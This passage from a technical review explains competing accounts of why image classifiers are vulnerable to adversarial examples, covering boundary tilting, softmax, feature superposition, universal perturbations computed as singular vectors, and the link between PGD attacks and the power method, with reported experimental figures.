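x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_d a_d,

and its label is the last sign, z_d. The theorem assumes a linear network whose output for the positive class is exactly z_d on every point, with the opposite output for the negative class. The positive output can then be written as w·x.

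Flipping any sign except the last leaves the output unchanged, so w must be perpendicular to the first d − 1 columns. Those columns span every direction but one, so w points along the component of a_d that is perpendicular to all of them. The length r of that component is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so it is usually around 1 or less, however large d is. A perturbation slightly longer than r moves any of the data points across the boundary.

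With high probability, every data point in one class is at least α√d from every point in the other, for some constant α. A classifier that gives each input the class of its nearest data point tolerates any perturbation shorter than half that distance, so its tolerance grows as √d, while the linear network's stays roughly constant.

This is an example of boundary tilting. The class means are a_d and −a_d, with lengths near √d, and the cosine of the angle between the boundary's normal and the line joining the means is r/‖a_d‖. That is roughly 1/√d, which for 3,072 inputs means a tilt of about 89 degrees. The tilt also improves accuracy. For large d, the untilted nearest-centroid classifier labels only about 84% of these points correctly, because the other columns disturb its score. The nearest-point classifier is both accurate and robust, but it isn't linear, so in this example being limited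 to a flat boundary does contribute to fragility, though not through the mechanism that Goodfellow's group described.

Gao and colleagues also reject the idea that classifiers are vulnerable because they tolerate much larger random noise than worst-case perturbations, since robust classifiers do too. In their data model, the nearest-point classifier tolerates random noise of length proportional to d and worst-case perturbations of length proportional to √d. The linear network tolerates random noise proportional to √d and worst-case perturbations of constant length. The ratio between the two tolerances therefore grows as √d for both classifiers, even though the nearest-point classifier is far more robust.

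To test the theorem, they trained linear networks with 12 inputs and 3,000 hidden units. They used r/‖a_d‖ to predict the remaining distance and compared the prediction with the cosine measured from the trained weights. Of 50 networks, 20 classified every training point correctly, and 18 of those had weights in nearly the predicted direction. For these 18, the predictions averaged 0.328 and the measurements averaged 0.365.

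This agreement is less impressive because the networks were selected for having weights that already match the prediction. The 2026 abstract lists ten networks with perfect training accuracy. For one of them, whose weights pointed in a very different direction from the predicted one, the prediction was 0.07 and the measurement 0.78. So a linear network can separate the training points without producing the exact outputs the theorem assumes, and its boundary may then be much less tilted.

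For non-linear networks the group has a weaker result, based on the linear approximation. A small step from one class toward another changes the outputs for both classes. An attacker can produce the same change using only the part of that step that lies in the plane of the two output gradients. If the gradients and the step are independent random vectors, that part is shorter than the full step by a factor of about √d. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because training is meant to make the gradients depend on the difference between classes.

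In experiments on small ReLU networks, the angle between the gradient and the class difference predicted the length of the attack well, and better than that assumption might suggest. The data were artificial and had very few inputs. With 17 inputs, the cosine of the angle averaged 0.153 for one class and 0.150 for the other, while the smallest successful perturbations averaged 0.155 and 0.146 times the distance set by the class difference.

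Gao and colleagues disagree with the account based on non-robust features. In their theorem, the fragile direction is part of a_d, which as a whole is a robust feature, so removing the fragile direction from the data would discard information that a robust classifier also needs. They cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* as evidence that networks trained on supposedly robust features still fail under stronger attacks, and conclude that the data alone can't explain fragility.

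### Linear outputs and probabilities that sum to one

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* tested whether linearity makes networks vulnerable when combined with the softmax function. Softmax makes the class probabilities sum to 1, so an attack that lowers the probability of the correct class must raise the probability of at least one other class. The network also cannot indicate that an image belongs to none of the classes.

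The researchers first trained fully connected MNIST networks with either a softmax, whose outputs must sum to one, or separate sigmoids, which give each class its own probability. Under FGSM, the sigmoid network was less confident. It also kept its accuracy better for perturbations below about 0.1, but became less accurate than the softmax network for larger ones. Removing the sum-to-one constraint alone did not make the network consistently more robust.

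They then removed the constraint and the linear weights of the final layer together. They tried a probabilistic neural network and a density estimator in place of that layer, and both were more accurate under FGSM than an ordinary linear layer with softmax, whether the earlier layers were convolutional or fully connected. As the attack grew stronger, the networks with these replacements also became less confident, while the ordinary networks made wrong predictions with high confidence.

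The paper concludes from this that linearity and the sum-to-one constraint have a stronger effect together. The experiment does not isolate that interaction, because it includes no network with both a non-linear final layer and a softmax. The researchers also chose FGSM as a weak attack, to keep the differences visible. A new output layer can make the loss gradient less informative without moving the boundary farther away, and a single gradient step can't distinguish a less informative gradient from a more distant boundary. The earlier layers kept their linear weights in every version, so even without these problems the result would apply only to the last layer.

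### Features that share directions

A network often represents more features than it has dimensions at a given layer. The directions for those features can't all be perpendicular, so activating one partly activates others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. If feature i has activation aᵢ and unit direction vᵢ, reading out feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features and measures interference. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, which keeps the sum small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, with signs chosen so that every term pushes the readout the same way. This is the same accumulation of small changes as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

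In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied this in networks small enough to analyse exactly. Each input contained evidence for k classes, and the correct label was the class with the most total evidence. A linear network passed this evidence through m hidden dimensions. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's prediction without changing the correct label, which was recomputed from the perturbed input.

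Suppose a network has four classes and two hidden dimensions, with class directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first logit is then x₁ − x₃ and the second is x₂ − x₄. For the input (1.0, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1), these logits are 0.9 and 0.7, so the network correctly chooses the first class. Changing the input to (0.95, 0.85, 0.15, 0.05) makes both logits 0.8, and any larger step in that direction makes the network choose the second class. Yet the input still has more evidence for the first class (0.95) than for the second (0.85). Half of the attack's effect came from changing the evidence for the third and fourth classes, which should not affect this choice.

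A network with as many hidden dimensions as classes can keep every class separate. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks on such networks in 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size. These networks are also linear classifiers without adversarial examples, but the task makes this almost true by definition, because a network that compares the evidence correctly changes its prediction only when the correct label changes.

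When there were fewer hidden dimensions than classes, PGD perturbations had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with the directions that the group predicted from the network's weights, compared with about zero for random directions. But the predicted direction is the gradient of the margin, which is the best ℓ2 attack on any linear network, so close agreement was expected with or without superposition. The experiments that varied the amount of superposition are better evidence, because robust accuracy fell steadily as the group added classes without adding hidden dimensions.

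The group also studied transfer between networks trained from different random starts. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, networks arranged their class directions differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of classes raised this to 33%, and a cyclic pattern of correlations across all classes raised it to 98%. With the cyclic pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement apart from a rotation, which does not affect the best attack. The similar-weights account of transfer therefore holds only when the data constrain how the features share directions.

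For real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the logits. For each class other than the original and the target, they used the logit's input gradient to predict how far the perturbation would move that logit. They compared this prediction with how much the class's direction in the last layer overlapped with the direction from the original class to the target. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the two was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

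This correlation describes the pattern of an attack, not how small a successful attack can be. With two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten logits apart from fixed offsets, so strong correlations between classes are hard to avoid. Accuracy on clean images was also only 58.7% with two dimensions, compared with 89.3% for ten. With ten dimensions, the correlation was weak among successful attacks, so overlap in the last layer explains little of their pattern. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the analysis uses the last layer's class directions and does not recover features from earlier layers.

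Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay had a similar effect. As the group increased it, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the network's representations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They present this as a refinement of the linear explanation. In their account, linearity makes gradient attacks possible, and the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive.

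Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They used a small model from Elhage and colleagues that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. The model packs in more features when they are rarer in the training data. Across 30 models, more superposition generally meant larger reconstruction errors under attack. But vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs along shared directions, so their arrangement matters as well as the amount of superposition. The model has no labels, so the experiment measures how much the output changes, not misclassification.

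Adversarial training had the reverse effect and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, average interference between features was twice as high in an ordinary model as in an adversarially trained one. These are the clearest interventions in the literature on superposition, but they were made only in a model designed to exhibit it.

Nobody can measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations by combining a few learned features. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign that these networks have less superposition. Adversarial training could also produce this result by making networks drop the brittle features that Ilyas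 and colleagues describe, which would leave less for the autoencoders to reconstruct.

They also counted active features on clean and attacked images. In the last of the four stages, clean images activated 126 features on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. The increase under PGD is consistent with an attack that exploits interference among many features. FGSM barely changed the count, so gradient attacks don't always cause a large rise in active features.

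Gorton and Lewis explain the success of training on relabelled adversarial images differently from Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, and that a new network can learn from those features. The accuracies on relabelled images fit both explanations. A direct test would change the amount of superposition in a full-sized network and measure whether its robustness changes, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing that.

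## One perturbation for many images: singular vectors of hidden layers

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that changes the predicted label of most images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found the first ones for large image classifiers (*Universal adversarial perturbations*, 2016). Khrulkov and Oseledets then computed such perturbations as singular vectors (*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, 2017).

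### The first universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli's group started with a perturbation of zero and went through a set of training images one at a time. If an image kept its label after they added the current perturbation, they found the smallest further change that would move the perturbed image to the decision boundary. They added that change to the perturbation and brought the result back within the size limit. After several passes, the perturbation fooled most of the set.

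The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. The group used 10,000 training images and an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, slightly above the usual 8. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the fooling rate across the six networks ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. The perturbation made for VGG-19 also fooled each of the other five networks on more than 53% of images.

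To explain these results, the group looked at the decision boundary near many different images. The smallest perturbation r(x) that takes image x to the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary there. They scaled these perturbations to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix:

N = [r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖, …, r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖].

For a unit vector v, the entries of Nᵀv are the cosines of the angles between v and the boundary normals. The top singular direction of N in input space maximizes the sum of the squares of these cosines. For a two-class linear classifier, all the normals lie along one line and N has a single non-zero singular value. If the normals pointed in random directions, the singular values would fall slowly. For CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, they fell quickly, so the normals at different images lie mostly in a subspace of few dimensions.

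Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a random vector of ℓ2 length 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images they had not used to compute N. A random vector of that length from the whole input space fooled the network on 10%, and the perturbation from their algorithm fooled it on 85%.

A rough calculation suggests that a flat boundary could account for the 38%. The group estimates that a typical image is at a distance of about 50 from the boundary. If the boundary's normal lies entirely in the 100-dimensional space, the random vector has a typical component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along it. Half of these components point away from the boundary and a few of the rest are too short to reach it, so the predicted fooling rate is about 40%. The agreement is partly luck, because the normals lie only partly in that space and an image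 can also cross a boundary other than the nearest one.

### What sharing adds to the account for one image

Every non-zero Jacobian has a direction of greatest gain, but that direction need not be similar for two different images. The linear account of a single image therefore doesn't predict universal perturbations, which also require sensitive directions to recur across images. Whether they recur depends on the trained network and the data.

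The perturbation must also have the right sign. In a two-class linear classifier, any perturbation that lowers the margin for one class raises it for the other, so a single vector can fool at most half of a balanced set of images. With 1,000 classes, an attacker can instead raise one label's logit until it exceeds almost every image's original top logit. Something similar happened with GoogLeNet, whose universal perturbation moved most images to a few dominant labels, although the algorithm did not specify any target.

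Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how much sharing an attacker needs against a two-class classifier. They scale each image's gradient to length 1 and compute the covariance matrix of these vectors. Let s be the sum of its k largest eigenvalues. For any α below √s, the share of images whose scaled gradient has a component shorter than α in the space of the top k eigenvectors is at most

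(1 − s)/(1 − α²).

With s = 0.8 and α = 0.5, this is 27%. So for at least 73% of images, if the boundary is flat, an attacker confined to those k directions needs a step at most twice as long as an unrestricted attacker. The perturbation can still differ between images within the shared space. Even with k = 1, the attacker can choose the sign separately for each image, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that one fixed vector fools them all.

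### Stacking the Jacobians of a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets did not use the decision boundary or the logits. They chose a hidden layer and looked for the perturbation that changes its output most. If fᵢ(x) is the output of layer i and Jᵢ(x) its Jacobian with respect to the image, then for a small perturbation ε

fᵢ(x + ε) − fᵢ(x) ≈ Jᵢ(x)ε.

They assumed that a large enough disturbance in this layer would change the predicted label. This objective requires no labels, and the linear approximation only has to hold up to the chosen layer.

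To find one perturbation for a batch of images, they placed the Jacobians of all the images on top of one another in a single tall matrix. Multiplying this matrix by ε gives the approximate change in every hidden unit for every image. The shared perturbation solves

maximise Σⱼ ‖Jᵢ(xⱼ)ε‖_q^q subject to ‖ε‖_∞ = 10,

where the sum runs over the images xⱼ. This is the problem of finding the (∞,q)-operator norm of the stacked matrix, and its solution is called an (∞,q)-singular vector.

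The shared perturbation may not be the best one for any single image. Suppose each of three inputs affects a separate hidden unit, with gains of 3, 0 and 2.5 for image A and 0, 3 and 2.5 for image B. Under an ℓ2 limit with q = 2, the best direction is the first input for A and the second for B. In the stacked matrix, the squared gains for the three inputs sum to 9, 9 and 12.5, so the top singular vector points along the third input, which is only second best for each image.

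A small batch may be enough because early layers respond similarly to different images. The first convolution is linear, so its Jacobian is the same for every image, and one image would be enough to find its top singular vector. The Jacobians of later layers differ between images only because different ReLUs are active and max-pooling selects different values.

### The power method under an ℓ∞ limit

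For the first pooling layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, the stacked matrix has about 7.7 trillion entries and would take up roughly 30 terabytes. Khrulkov and Oseledets therefore used a power method that needs only products with the matrix J and its transpose. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each round computes

ε ← sign(Jᵀψ(Jε)), with ψ(y) = sign(y)|y|^(q−1)

applied to each entry. For q = 2, ψ leaves the hidden changes as they are, and this is the sign version of the power method described earlier. After the final round, they multiply ε by 10, so every pixel value moves by the full 10 steps, up or down.

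Each round solves two easier problems exactly. It first holds the perturbation fixed and finds the best weights for the hidden changes, which are ψ(Jε) up to scale. It then holds those weights fixed and finds the best perturbation, which takes the sign of each entry of Jᵀψ(Jε). The gain therefore never falls from one round to the next, though the method may not reach the maximum. If the batch is a single image and the "layer" is the loss, J has one row, the loss gradient, and the solution is the FGSM perturbation.

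The exponent q determines how much the largest hidden changes count. With q = 1, the method maximises the sum of absolute changes, while a very large q makes it concentrate on the largest one. In the example with images A and B, raising q from 2 to 10 under the same ℓ2 limit makes the first or second input the best choice, because 3¹⁰ is about three times 2 × 2.5¹⁰. Either choice leaves one of the two images unchanged, so a large q can favour a perturbation that affects only one image over one that affects both.

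On VGG-19, the fooling rate rose with q up to about 5. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, later applied the method to nine other networks and found no general advantage for large q. The best value ranged from 1 to 5 across networks.

### Fooling rates and singular values

For their main experiments, Khrulkov and Oseledets set q to 10 and used the same 64 images to attack several layers of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50. They tested each perturbation on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table lists their results for the four layers they report for both VGG networks.

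| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

The best rate for ResNet50 was 44%, from its first convolution. The paper's headline figure of more than 60% applies only to VGG-19, where q = 5 gave about 63%. The method's main advantage was that it needed few images. With 16 images it reached 56% on VGG-19, whereas the 2016 algorithm reached only about 20% with 128 images and needed around 3,000 for 60%.

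Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the largest singular value could measure a network's robustness. They observe that singular values are generally largest in VGG-19 and smallest in ResNet50, which roughly matches the order of the best fooling rates. But they compare only three networks, and at all four layers in the table VGG-16 has the larger singular value while VGG-19 has the higher best fooling rate. The relation also fails within VGG-16, where the third convolution of block 3 has more than five times the singular value of the second pooling layer but a slightly lower fooling rate. This is partly because a hidden layer's scale is arbitrary, as with the layer norms of 2013.

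The perturbations transferred well between networks. The one made for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, compared with 52% and 44% for the perturbations made for those networks. So the singular vector of a network's own hidden layer does not always change more of its labels than one computed from another network.

Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that their perturbations look like patterns of edges, and proposed that the perturbations disrupt the edge detection that most image classifiers learn in their early layers. Tsuzuku (2019) offers a related explanation in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*. The singular vectors of a linear convolutional layer are Fourier basis functions, which are regular wave patterns. In experiments on several architectures and datasets, networks were sensitive to waves of certain frequencies. Such waves account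 for at least some universal perturbations that transfer.

### Sparse and data-free successors

Kuvshinova's group adapted the power method to produce perturbations that change only a few pixels. After each multiplication by Jᵀ, their version keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number it keeps. Using 256 images and changing 5% of pixels, they fooled six of the nine networks on more than half of the test images. The highest fooling rate was 94.8%, for ResNet152, and the lowest was 15.2%, for EfficientNetB3.

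The original dense method reached between 13% and 50% on the same networks, but the comparison is uneven because the dense perturbations could change each value by at most 10/255, while the sparse ones could change the selected pixels by the full range. The sparse perturbations are therefore several times as long in ℓ2 norm. They are also clearly visible as scattered dots, though a person can still recognise the image.

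Newer methods achieve much higher rates under the original limit of 10. *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) lists rates of 52% on VGG-16 and 60% on VGG-19 for the singular-vector method, compared with 98.4% and 97.7% for the best method in its comparison that uses training images.

Yan and Tian's own method uses no real images. It computes the top right singular vector of each linear layer's weight matrix, then adjusts the perturbation by gradient steps until the disturbance reaching each layer aligns as closely as possible with that layer's singular vector. It reached 93.4% and 92.3% on the VGG networks, but only 60.4% on GoogLeNet and 65.5% on ResNet152. Yan and Tian argue from the product of the layer norms that linear layers dominate a network's vulnerability, but that product is usually a very loose bound. The high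 rates on the VGG networks are better evidence that the singular vectors of the weights are useful to an attacker.

### Linearity through the remaining layers

A high fooling rate shows that the disturbance in the hidden layer often changes the label, but not that the later layers are linear. Suppose a perturbation moves a hidden value h from 0 to 2, exactly as the Jacobian predicts, and the remaining layers compute a margin of 1 − h². The slope of the margin at h = 0 is zero, so the linear approximation of the whole network predicts no change, but the true margin falls from 1 to −3 and the label changes. The opposite perturbation would lower the margin by the same amount, which is impossible for a linear margin.

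A direct test would compare the actual change in the logits with the change that the full input Jacobian predicts for the same perturbation. Khrulkov and Oseledets don't report this comparison or measure how accurate the approximation is at the hidden layer.

Kuvshinova and colleagues came closer to testing the hidden layer by comparing the dense singular-vector method with an attack that maximises the actual change in a layer instead of its linear approximation. The singular vectors had the higher fooling rate on eight of nine networks, so linearising the early layers may weaken the attack only slightly. However, the group searched for the best layer for the singular vectors but ran the other attack on the layers that suited the sparse method.

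There is also evidence that curvature helps universal perturbations. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli's group considered a flat boundary whose normals lie in an m-dimensional space. If every image is at distance 1 from the boundary, a shared perturbation of length on the order of √m is enough to fool most of them, provided its sign can be chosen separately for each image. For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, and the resulting perturbations are too large to explain the small ones that succeed.

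The group then looked for directions in which the boundary curves towards many images at once, so that a step crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat boundary. They found such directions for LeNet, a small CIFAR-10 network, using 100 training images. Random vectors from the space of these directions fooled nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length required with random noise. Random vectors from the space of boundary normals did worse. A carefully chosen vector from that space might have narrowed the gap, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that universal perturbations work because networks are too linear. The result is compatible with the success of hidden-layer singular vectors, since a network can be nearly linear up to an early layer and still have a strongly curved decision boundary.

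## Repeated gradient attacks as a power method: Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann

Khrulkov and Oseledets used the power method to find singular vectors. PGD wasn't designed to find them, but Roth and colleagues proved that under certain conditions each PGD step is one round of the power method on the input Jacobian, so repeated steps lead towards the top singular vector. If this also holds for the attacks people use in practice, adversarial training should shrink the Jacobian's largest singular value, and penalising that value directly should protect a network about as well as adversarial training does. Roth and colleagues tested both predictions on CIFAR-10.

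### A PGD step as two passes

Each PGD step begins with a forward pass, which runs the network on the current perturbed image and takes the derivative of the attack's loss with respect to the logits. This derivative, u, is the direction in logit space that raises the loss fastest. The backward pass then uses the chain rule to compute Jᵀu, the input direction that moves the logits furthest along u. PGD takes a step of size α in that direction and, if necessary, moves the result back within the size limit.

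A round of the power method also multiplies a logit vector u by Jᵀ. The table compares the two procedures under an ℓ2 limit.

| | PGD step | Power-method round |
|---|---|---|
| Output direction u | gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the logits | Jv, the logit change caused by the previous direction v |
| Input direction | Jᵀu, with J taken at the current perturbed image | Jᵀu, with J taken at the original image |
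| Update | adds a step to the current perturbation | replaces the previous direction |

### The equivalence theorem

The main theorem of Roth and colleagues removes each of these differences by assumption. It has three conditions:

- The attack maximises ‖f(x*) − f(x)‖_q, the ℓq distance between the logits of the perturbed image x* and those of the clean image x.
- The whole ball of allowed perturbations, those with ℓp size at most ε, lies in one linear region.
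- The step size α tends to infinity.

Here p and q can each be 1, 2 or ∞. Under these conditions, PGD-based adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the (p,q)-operator norm of J, computed by the power method. The two training objectives are equal:

L(x) + λ max ‖f(x*) − f(x)‖_q = L(x) + λε‖J‖ₚ,q,

where L(x) is the loss on the clean image, the maximum is over all allowed x*, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

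The proof is short when p = q = 2. With an infinite step size, projecting back onto the ε-ball keeps only the direction of the latest step, so the perturbation after each step is εv for some unit vector v. Inside one linear region, this perturbation changes the logits by εJv. The gradient of the ℓ2 distance with respect to the logits points along this change, so u is Jv up to scale. The Jacobian is the same everywhere in the region, so the backward pass multiplies u by Jᵀ and gives JᵀJv up to scale, which is one iteration of the power method.

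Under an ℓ2 limit, the condition on α matters least. With a finite step, PGD adds some positive multiple c of JᵀJδ to the current perturbation δ, which multiplies the component along vᵢ by 1 + cσᵢ². The component along v₁ still grows fastest, so PGD approaches the same direction as the power method, but more slowly. In the earlier example with rows (4, 1) and (4, −1), σ₁² is 32 and σ₂² is 2. Each round of the power method shrinks the v₂ component relative to the v₁ component by a factor of 16, compared with 3.5 for a PGD step with c = 0.1.

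The linear-region condition is much stricter, because a perturbation leaves the region as soon as one hidden unit switches on or off. Roth and colleagues found that about 3% of units switch under an attack of realistic size, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to such attacks. They expect the equivalence to hold approximately as long as the Jacobian stays nearly constant, and they rely on experiments to support this.

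The theorem also doesn't guarantee that either procedure finds the best perturbation. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, give a counterexample for p = 2 and q = ∞, where the operator norm is the length of the longest row. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) has norm 2. But for about 30% of random starting directions, the second output is larger than the first, so the iteration selects the second row, stays there and returns 1. Under the theorem's conditions, a PGD attack that maximises the largest logit change would get stuck in the same place.

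### Cross-entropy chooses a different output direction

Most PGD attacks maximise cross-entropy loss instead of a distance between logits. The output direction u is then the vector r from earlier, the predicted probabilities minus the target. The previous perturbation affects u only through those probabilities, and u generally differs from the Jv used in the power method.

Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 60% for cat, 30% for dog and 10% for truck. Then u is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). If the attack succeeds and the probabilities become 8%, 90% and 2%, u becomes (−0.92, 0.90, 0.02). This is close to (−1, 1, 0), the direction that lowers cat's logit and raises dog's equally. Within a single linear region, the backward pass then gives nearly the direction that reduces cat's margin over dog fastest, whatever the Jacobian's singular vectors are.

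With two classes, u always points along (−1, 1) or (1, −1), so repeating the step within a linear region gives the same direction as the first gradient. In the network with rows (4, 1) and (4, −1), that direction is already the shortest path to the decision boundary. An attack that maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed logits instead converges to v₁ or −v₁, which leaves the margin unchanged. The theorem therefore connects PGD to the top singular vector only for attacks that ignore the label.

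Cross-entropy attacks can still end up near v₁ if σ₁ is dominant enough or u lies along u₁, but whether trained classifiers meet either condition is an empirical question. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann used cross-entropy for their attacks on CIFAR-10, so those experiments test whether the spectral account holds beyond the cases the theorem covers.

### Alignment with the singular vectors

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network, which was their main test case, and a wide residual network, WRN-28-10. Their attacks took 10 PGD steps, each a fifth of the limit on perturbation size. They set that limit to the smallest value at which the ordinary network misclassified nearly all perturbed images, which was 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1.75 in ℓ2. The ℓ2 limit may not be comparable with the usual benchmark limit of 0.5, because they rescaled images to unit variance.

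Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann computed the full singular value decomposition of the Jacobian at 200 random test images and at their perturbed versions. Adversarial perturbations aligned strongly with the leading right singular vectors and less with those that had smaller singular values. This held for every training method. Perturbations showed no such alignment with the singular vectors of a random network.

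These Jacobians describe the penultimate layer, whose outputs the last weight matrix W turns into logits. If H is the Jacobian of the penultimate layer, the logits' Jacobian is WH, and the two can have different top singular vectors. Suppose H has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and W has rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). The top singular vector of H is (1, 0), but moving the input in that direction does not change the logits. The top singular vector of WH is (0, 1).

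The penultimate layer is in one respect a more informative choice than the logits. The loss gradient of a ten-class network always lies in the span of the logit Jacobian's ten leading singular vectors, so strong alignment with those ten as a group is guaranteed. Alignment with the leading singular vectors of the penultimate layer's Jacobian isn't guaranteed, because that layer has many more outputs.

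But a single gradient's alignment with the singular vectors would also fall with rank. The loss gradient is HᵀWᵀr, where r is prediction minus target, and its component along each right singular vector of H is proportional to that vector's singular value. If the singular values are 10, 5, 2 and 1 and Wᵀr projects equally onto the four left singular vectors, the gradient's cosines with the right singular vectors are 0.88, 0.44, 0.18 and 0.09. The pattern that Roth's group measured therefore doesn't show that PGD works as a power method. Comparing one step with ten would be a better test, since the power method should concentrate more of the perturbation on v₁ with each round, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

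Strong alignment with the leading singular vectors also does not mean that a perturbation matches the first, v₁. A perturbation whose cosine with v₁ is 0.6 is still 53 degrees away from it, and 64% of its squared length lies in other directions. In Sun's measurements on neural operators, repeated gradient attacks ended about 75 degrees from v₁.

The alignment with v₁ also weakened as perturbations grew, for every training method. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann attribute this to the growing error of the linear approximation. Adversarial training and the spectral penalty both gave closer alignment than ordinary training. The singular vector at the clean image therefore predicts attacks on defended networks better than attacks on ordinary networks, whose fragility it was supposed to explain.

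### Singular values and robustness after training

To test the equivalence in training, Roth and colleagues compared four methods: ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and training with each of two penalties. The first penalty was on the largest singular value of the Jacobian at each training image, using ten power-method rounds to find v₁. The second, proposed by Yoshida and Miyato, was on the spectral norm of each layer's weights, which does not depend on the images. Roth and colleagues tuned the penalties so that clean accuracy roughly matched that of adversarial training.

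| Training | Clean accuracy, 7-layer network | Clean accuracy, WRN-28-10 | Singular values | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 96.3% | large | low |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 83.6% | 91.8% | much smaller | high |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value | 84.6% | 91.3% | much smaller | about the same as adversarial training |
| Penalty on layer norms | 81.5% | – | almost unchanged | little better than ordinary |

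The match between adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty held on both architectures. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann also trained networks on mixtures of the two objectives and found that they could gradually replace one with the other. But the penalty saves no computation, because finding v₁ takes as many passes through the network as a PGD attack.

This result is good evidence that the two methods have similar effects, but weaker evidence that the spectral norm itself is what matters. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann preferred a version of the penalty that runs the network at x + εv₁ and penalises the squared change in the logits, because it was more numerically stable. With ε at 1.75, this trains the network to respond little to a perturbation of the same length as the attack's. It suppresses any nonlinear response along v₁ as well as the singular value, so it is close to adversarial training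 with a different loss.

The penalty on layer norms may have failed because it bounds the network's gain everywhere, including regions where no images occur. Roth and colleagues point out that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant around each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes. A global bound penalizes those sharp changes, even though they are harmless. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives another reason. Shrinking a weight matrix reduces the effect of an attack and the clean margin by the same factor, so the attack remains just as successful.

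The same concern applies to inferring robustness from singular values. Whether an attack changes the label depends on the ratio of margin to gain, and Roth's group reports no margins. The singular values it reports are also those of a hidden layer, whose scale is arbitrary. Adversarial training doesn't always reduce the largest singular value, σ₁. In Sun's experiment on Darcy flow, σ₁ nearly doubled while the damage from attacks fell by more than four-fifths.

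Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann's measurements of linearity raise a different problem for the linear account. They compared the penultimate layer's actual output at a perturbed image with the output predicted from the Jacobian at the clean image. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both made the prediction error much smaller than ordinary training did, up to the perturbation size used in training. The Jacobian's largest singular value also rose sharply in ordinary networks as the image moved away from the clean one, but stayed low in networks trained with either defense.

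Scale could explain part of this difference. The group measured the error in absolute terms, so dividing every hidden output by ten would divide the error by ten without making the network any more linear. The group also added uniform noise to images and measured the share of units that kept their on/off state, which doesn't depend on scale. Both defences raised this share around test images but not around random points far from the data. The larger linear regions around images suggest that the defended networks are more linear there. If being too linear made networks fragile, as Goodfellow's group proposed, training that removes the fragility should make them less linear.

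### Whether one gradient step is too weak a defence

Roth and colleagues use their theorem to explain why training against a single gradient step, or penalising the size of the input gradient, protects poorly against repeated attacks. Each method makes one backward pass, which is equivalent to at most one round of the power method, and one round usually approximates v₁ poorly. They argue that these defences therefore leave the most dangerous direction unprotected.

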